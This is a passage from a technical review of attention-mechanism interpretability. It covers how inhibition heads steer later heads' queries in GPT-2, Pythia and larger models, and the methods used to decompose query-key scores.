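QK attribution depends on the quality of the autoencoder. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid autoencoders and work directly with queries and keys. A researcher chooses a property, such as belonging to the category the prompt asks about, and collects keys that match the query in that property and keys that don't. The method then calculates

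ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs

If the two sets of keys differ only in the property, everything unrelated to it cancels. The singular directions of ΔC show where the query and the key represent the property, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions it takes up.

The researchers first tested the method on a single attention head that they had trained to pick one of 16 items. Each item contained two hidden codes, and the query contained the codes of the item to pick. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each code as long as both fitted into the head's query and key vectors. When the researchers swapped the parts of two items' keys that lay along the recovered directions for both codes, all the attention moved from one item to the other. Swapping along random directions had much less effect. If the codes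 had too many dimensions to fit, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the method no longer separated them correctly.

They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads in Llama attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping keys in the resulting five-dimensional space moved much, but not all, of the attention to an item from another category.

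In another test, the prompt listed objects in different boxes, such as the jam in one and the hat in another, and Llama had to identify the box that held a particular object. The heads used both the object's place in the list, which took up two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took up nine or ten. Swapping either part of the keys moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. These two signals resemble the position and token signals in the name task, where identifying a name should also take more dimensions than identifying one of two positions.

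The method also shows how much of a score remains unexplained. Lee and colleagues split the query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. Each part's dot product with a key gives its share of the score. In their example, the remainder contributed to the scores. If the order and identity parts overlap, their shares depend on which one the researcher removes first.

Contrastive covariance needs no training, but it can find only properties that someone thought to test. For inhibition, a researcher could compare the keys of repeated names with those of other names. The language-model tests in the paper all involve heads that attend to a match, so we don't yet know how well the method works when a head attends away from one.

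### A score is not an attention weight

A more basic limitation for studying inhibition is that QK attribution explains one score at a time, but attention depends on how the scores of all positions compare. In the invented example, a list of the pairs behind Mary's score would omit the pair that matters most, since that pair lowers John's score. The largest entry on the list, worth 3.0, doesn't affect the choice between the names because John's score includes it too.

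Kamath and colleagues calculated contributions at every position, including negative ones. But they had no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects and found the ones they report by inspecting the results manually.

Negative contributions aren't enough to identify inhibition either. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated scores between pairs of autoencoder features from the weights alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, the totals were negative in nearly all layers. This doesn't mean that the features mostly inhibit attention, because lowering every score equally leaves the attention pattern unchanged.

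To include competition between keys, Liu and Deng applied the softmax to each feature's scores, treating every feature in the dictionary as a key. They then selected features whose simulated attention was concentrated on a few keys and removed them from real prompts. The typical effect on attention was at least 43 times that of removing a comparable unselected feature. For features selected because they attract attention as keys, it was at least 9 times as large. Simulated competition can therefore find features that steer attention. But it can't show which token a feature suppresses on a real prompt, because there the competing keys are those of the prompt's tokens.

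A simple improvement is to subtract one token's list from another's. In the invented example, the shared 3.0 and 0.5 cancel, and the negative pair accounts for 2.0 of Mary's 2.3-point lead. ACC++, the singular-direction method, makes a similar comparison across all positions at once. A researcher using features could do the same, but would need another list of thousands of pairs for each competing token.

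Even a complete comparison would miss features that are inactive because something suppressed them. In Ge and colleagues' account of the "Mary and John" sentence, the suppressed feature has an activation of zero, so it doesn't appear in any score. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a general problem with attribution graphs, which show only active features. In one case they found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This requires a second prompt, which these methods were meant to avoid.

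A head can also attend less to a token when no earlier component has lowered that token's score. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues found many examples of this in GPT-2 small (*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, 2025). They trained autoencoders on each head's output and tried to use simple rules, such as "then" following an earlier "if", to predict when a feature would be active. Around 100 such rules described most features well, though less well in later layers.

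The exceptions often involved a distractor, a token that draws attention away from the one the rule depends on. For example, one feature responds to the "com" at the end of web addresses, but responds much less if "twitter" also appears, because the head attends to "twitter" instead. For features in the first layer, the researchers confirmed this by adding one to four distracting words to the start of real examples. Each added word lowered the activation further. Distractors seem to be common, but the paper's figures for the share of features that have one range from over a quarter to a majority.

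Attention to a token can fall because inhibition lowers the token's own score or because another token, a distractor, has a high score. These cases can look the same in the attention weights. Telling them apart requires the scores before the softmax, which QK attribution explains.

### Shorter lists

Several groups have tried to reduce the number of feature pairs. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features for queries and keys together, so that each query feature could match only one key feature. With n features on each side, this leaves n pairs instead of n². But the features reproduced a head's attention accurately only when many were active at once, and about a thousand of them, all related to induction, accounted for nearly all of the attention they reproduced. The researchers suspected that matching along single directions was too restrictive.

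Later results support that suspicion. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, the score needed at least two independent kinds of match. This is compatible with the tracing results, in which a few singular directions explain a head's attention on one prompt, because the head may use different directions on other prompts.

Changing the model is another option. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further to use as few connections between tokens as possible while keeping their prediction error close to the original. Each connection has a gate that is either open or closed. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B used 0.44%, with little loss of performance.

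The explanations became smaller. Across a set of tasks that included the name task, explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. In attribution graphs for GPT-2, each connection between features involved 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. When the model had to give the opposite of "large", five heads accounted for most of the effect, compared with more than forty in the original.

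These results describe the retrained model, which may not solve a task in the same way as the original. Inhibition in particular could change, because Draye and colleagues apply the gates after the softmax, so the remaining attention weights no longer have to add up to 1. A head can therefore stop reading from "John" without reading more from "Mary", which an ordinary head can't do.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite the model's weights while leaving its behaviour nearly unchanged. They approximate a weight matrix as the product of two mostly zero matrices, so each intermediate unit reads from only a few entries of the input vector and writes to only a few entries of the output vector. On several tasks, including the name task, the resulting circuits had fewer connections than transcoder circuits with the same accuracy.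 But most of the comparisons replaced a single MLP matrix, so they are weaker evidence about attention scores. The method also worked in GPT-2 small when the researchers replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once, but only after they had trained the remaining weights further.

### Functions spread over several heads

A head may not be a natural unit to explain, though all these explanations of scores treat it as one. Under the hypothesis of attention superposition, a model has more attention functions than heads, so one function can be spread over several heads and one head can take part in several functions. Some of the feature pairs behind a head's score might then belong to an unrelated function, or another head might cancel their effects.

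Jermyn and colleagues tested this in an 18-layer model with features that could each combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. In another experiment, representing the values from two layers together took about half as many active features as representing them separately, so some functions may also extend across layers. They described both results as preliminary and called the first a moderate reason to believe in superposition.

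He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B with thousands of small heads trained to reproduce the layer's output. Each small head writes along one direction, and only a few are active at a time. About 25% of the small heads performed functions that were spread over several of the original heads. For example, one small head continues repeated phrases containing "you", a function split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. Another small head, in layer 8, attends to the previous subject and suppresses copying of it.

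The name task has some of this structure, since four inhibition heads together redirect several name movers. QK attribution can handle the four inhibition heads if they all write part of the same feature at END, because the autoencoder reads their sum and the feature appears once in a name mover's list. But each name mover still has its own list, and head 10.0 responds differently to the names in its query than 9.6 and 9.9 do. Head loadings measure how much each of these heads contributes to the output, but they don't combine the separate lists into one explanation. The small heads in He and colleagues' replacement layers would provide a single list for each function. However, their training only required them to match what the original layer writes, so they may produce the same output by attending to different tokens than the original heads do.

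## Does the same arrangement appear in other tasks, prompts and models?

In 2023, Merullo and colleagues tested whether inhibition heads also appear outside GPT-2 small and the name task. They first looked for the same circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads and ranked the correct name above the other one on every prompt they tried. By path patching into the queries of the late copying heads, they identified heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.14 as inhibition heads. As in GPT-2 small, duplicate token and induction heads feed into the values of these inhibition heads.

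In GPT-2 medium, negative head 19.1 attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps with the task. The negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name instead. No other head in GPT-2 medium had a larger direct effect on the logit difference than 19.1. The heads that influence its query are mostly separate from those that influence the name movers' queries, so the model can direct 19.1 and the name movers to different names.

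### A task about colours

The second task gives a solved example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Here too, earlier heads steer the copying heads by changing their queries. Heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, attend from the last token to the object in the question and pass on its identity. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Unlike the inhibition heads in the name task, which steer the copying heads away from a position, the content gatherers steer them toward one.

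Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the two circuits. Of the 32 heads across both circuits, 25 (78%) were shared. The other seven were the three inhibition heads and the negative head from the name task, and three content gatherers from the colour task. The overlap is therefore evidence that the model reuses the heads that detect repetition and those that copy, but not evidence that it reuses the inhibition heads.

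The overlap can be much smaller. In a task where the model had to complete a year so that it was later than another, only 3 of the circuit's 18 components also belonged to the name circuit. When the model had to name a country's capital, the late heads depended mostly on their values at the country's name. That prompt contains only one country, so a signal for choosing between candidates matters less.

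### Making the inhibition heads act on colours

The inhibition heads were active in the colour task but didn't help. They attended to the right colour as well as the wrong ones, and patching their effect on the copying heads' queries improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. Merullo and colleagues then overwrote the attention weights of the three inhibition heads and negative head 19.1 at the last token, so that each head split its attention equally between the two wrong colours.

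| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. The paper gives the third inhibition head as 13.14 in the path patching results but as 13.13 for this intervention, so one of the numbers may be wrong.

The copying heads behaved as expected from the name circuit. On prompts the model had already answered correctly, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Head 12.3 also lowers the logit of the colour it attends to, but the researchers judged this effect too small to explain the improvement.

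The 93.7% result shows that the connection from the inhibition heads to the copying heads works for colours as well as names. It doesn't measure the model's own ability, because the researchers had to know the wrong answers to choose where the heads should look. Similarly, in the list task in GPT-2 small, the inhibition heads' directions could select an object once researchers had set them correctly.

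Merullo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that GPT-2 medium can't use this connection by itself because the necessary information arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the inhibition heads may read the residual stream before it fully represents which object the question is about.

### Sentences in which both names occur twice

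Wang and colleagues summarised the name circuit as a three-step algorithm that discards any repeated name, so it gives no answer if both names occur twice. They found that GPT-2 small usually still gave the correct name the higher probability on such prompts, but they tested only the full model.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also tested the 26-head circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In one version of the prompt, they repeated the correct name by adding a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Another version mentions Mary three times and John twice. They used 200 prompts of each kind.

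| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit relative to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only John repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The full model's odds in favor of Mary fall as her name recurs, but they are still about 8 to 1 in the second row and 3 to 1 in the third. The circuit barely changes, although the algorithm it supposedly implements should fail on these prompts.

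Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test the circuit, which keeps a head's output only at the positions where the original account gives that head a role. For duplicate token and induction heads, the only such position is the second "John". The test therefore erases whatever these heads write at the second "Mary", so the inhibition heads receive evidence of repetition for only one name, which is always the wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", and it doesn't happen in the full model.

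In the full model, head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to answer correctly.

The researchers then restored the missing connections. Adding 10 connections from the second "Mary" to the circuit's original 110 reduced its logit difference from 2.72 to 1.62, which is 77% of the full model's. For the third kind of prompt, adding 20 connections reduced it from 3.17 to 0.97, which is 79% of the full model's. Neither change required a new head, and the original name movers and inhibition heads still had the largest effects in a new round of path patching. The heads that signal a repetition at the second "Mary" now worked against the correct answer, as expected if the inhibition heads respond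 to either name.

How the model chooses between two repeated names is still unclear. Both the model and the enlarged circuit do better when Mary, the correct answer, comes first. Nainani and colleagues propose that previous-token head 2.2 makes the choice, because it responds mainly to whichever name comes first. But when Mary comes first, that preference should strengthen the signal that "Mary" is repeated, which would increase the inhibition of the correct answer and make performance worse. Head 2.2's preference therefore can't explain the result without some further mechanism.

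### A repeated name inside a place name

An informal experiment in 2026 repeated the correct name where it doesn't refer to a person. For example, John and Mary go to "Mary Park", and John then gives someone a drink. The control sentence has "Cedar Park" instead. Across 128 matched pairs, built from 8 templates and 16 pairs of names, the extra name lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average. The correct name had the higher logit in 94.5% of the sentences with the extra name and 95.4% of the control sentences.

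The duplicate token heads detected the repetition. From the "Mary" in "Mary Park", they put an average of 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the first "Mary". But the inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John". One didn't change, and two shifted noticeably towards the extra "Mary" without preferring it. The experiment recorded attention and logits but included no patching, so it doesn't establish why the extra name had so little effect.

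A likely explanation is that the inhibition heads pass on information only from the positions they attend to, so a repetition elsewhere has little influence through them. They may attend to the subject of a recent clause. "Mary" is a subject in "Mary was happy", which drew half of head 8.6's attention, but not in "Mary Park". The two experiments also differ in sentence structure and in the position of the extra name, so comparing them isn't a controlled test.

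These results leave the roles of the heads largely intact, but they are evidence against the rule that the model discards every repeated name. Nainani and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the evaluation method, because averaging outputs at unlisted positions can give the circuit information about the answer. In the ACC++ traces, changes in wording, name order and language could change which signals passed between heads, so a circuit tested on one kind of sentence may need extra connections for another.

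### Inhibition heads in Pythia

The Pythia models are useful for comparison because their developers trained them at many sizes and saved versions throughout training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extracted circuits from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each saved version, they used gradient estimates to find a small circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

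A study of Pythia models reports that individual heads can gain or lose a role during training while the overall algorithm stays the same, and that the algorithm is similar across model sizes. Name mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in all the models, around the time the models learned the task. Unlike in GPT-2 small, copy suppression heads in Pythia help with the task, because they mostly lower the logit of the repeated name.

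There is less agreement about the inhibition heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists heads 6.6, 7.2 and 7.9 in Pythia-160M, following Tigges and colleagues. In 2024 path patching experiments, Merullo and colleagues found evidence for only one, head 6.6, which acts on head 9.5. They also found that induction head 4.11 has a strong value connection to the part of 6.6 that carries the inhibition. This matches the sequence in GPT-2 small.

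However, Merullo and colleagues describe head 9.5 as a mover head, whereas the list calls it a copy suppression head. The difference matters because steering a head away from the repeated name helps if the head copies names, but not if it suppresses that name. The list's label of 2.6 as a previous-token head is also doubtful, because on 150 passages of ordinary text, the head gave its highest attention weight to the previous token only 42% of the time.

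### Very small models trained only on the task

The one-layer, two-head model that Adhikari trained only on the name task doesn't need inhibition heads. One head's output roughly represents the sum of the two names, and the other's represents the correct name minus the wrong one. When the model adds the two outputs, the wrong name largely cancels.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, where the first head can affect the second. To find out how, the paper subtracts the first head's output from the input to the second head's query, key or value:

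| Input without the first head's output | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query | about 100% |
| Value | about 93% |
| Key | about 27% |

According to the paper's abstract, the second layer uses information from the first mainly through query-key interactions. But in these measurements, the model depends heavily on queries and values and much less on keys.

The dependence on the query resembles the inhibition pathway in GPT-2 small, but the experiment doesn't show whether the first head lowers attention to the repeated name. The second head attends partly to the second mention of that name, where the first head has gathered information about the earlier names. It may copy part of the answer from that position, which would explain why the values matter so much. Each training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the results don't show how either model would handle unfamiliar names.

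### Do models with different seeds use the same heads?

In November 2026, He and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same size that Stanford researchers had trained. Those five differ from one another only in the random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and other random choices in training. All six models gave the correct name a higher probability than the incorrect one at least 98.9% of the time.

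In each model, He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that switched the answer in more than 90% of cases when replaced at END.

| Model | Smallest set above 90% | Answers switched | Heads needed to exceed 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% | 3 |
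| Seed 777 | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% | 2 |

GPT-2 small's set consists of its inhibition heads without 7.3, the weakest of the four.

At the 90% threshold, all five Stanford models need two heads, so the seed alone doesn't explain the contrast with GPT-2 small. The Stanford models also differ from it in their training procedure and in how they scale attention scores. Changing only the seed does matter at the 95% threshold, where three of the models need two heads and two need three.

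These counts depend strongly on the threshold. In the seed 21 model, the best pair of heads switched 93.7% to 96.3% of answers during the last half of training. The number of heads needed to exceed 95% therefore went from two to three and back to two, while accuracy on the task hardly changed. But the models also differ on a measure that doesn't use a threshold. The most effective single head switched 29 to 48% of answers in the Stanford models and only 7% in GPT-2 small.

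Head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so head 8.6 in the seed 343 model doesn't necessarily do what 8.6 does in GPT-2 small. However, each pair combines a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10. In GPT-2 small, layer 8 contains inhibition heads and layers 9 and 10 contain name movers, so each pair might consist of an inhibition head and a name mover. This is a guess, and testing it would require path patching into the later heads' queries.

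### What the same heads do on ordinary text

A head's behaviour in one task may be only part of what it does. For example, GPT-2 small's inhibition heads are also active in lists, and head 8.10 acts partly as a negative head on ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying heads across a wide range of text and applies it to four heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It doesn't present any of the four as an inhibition head, but the cases show how a single task can give a misleading picture of what a head does.

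Researchers first noticed one head because it helps the model track line length. On ordinary text, it also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up years such as 1776. These three behaviours have little in common. Another head selects the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant to what comes next. Luger and colleagues think this is one general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced.

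A third head can avoid particular tokens without an inhibition head. It was tested on 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's own weights suppress attention to the cities that do belong to the country. A country and its cities have somewhat similar vectors in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the similarity is −0.47 for those cities and about zero for foreign ones.

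Earlier heads can still affect where this head attends. In a passage about Zambia, it attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features there, which the later head reads through its key. Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. This is key composition, whereas inhibition heads work through the query.

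The study probably couldn't have found every form of inhibition, because Luger and colleagues examined one query and one key at a time. They acknowledge that this misses any behaviour that depends on competition between keys.

### Models above two billion parameters

The evidence for inhibition heads in larger models is thin and mostly indirect. Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm stays similar across model sizes up to Pythia-2.8B. They left the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because of the compute it required.

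He and colleagues applied their answer-switching test to models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. At the 90% threshold, the name task required two to four heads in Granite 3.1 2B, three to six in Qwen2.5 3B, and two to seven in Qwen2.5 7B. These models have 576 to 1,280 heads each, so a small group can still control the answer, but these heads could be inhibition heads, name movers or both.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) measured the importance of individual heads in Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B by removing each one and recording how much the logit difference fell across 20 sentences. This method can't distinguish an inhibition head from a name mover, and self-repair can hide the importance of either.

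The evidence is stronger that heads in larger models steer later heads through their queries. Gandikota and colleagues showed that one group of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct affects the answer by changing the queries of another group. The experiment didn't test whether the first group lowers attention to a particular token. That group could equally work by drawing the later heads' attention to the right position, as the content gatherers do in GPT-2 medium.
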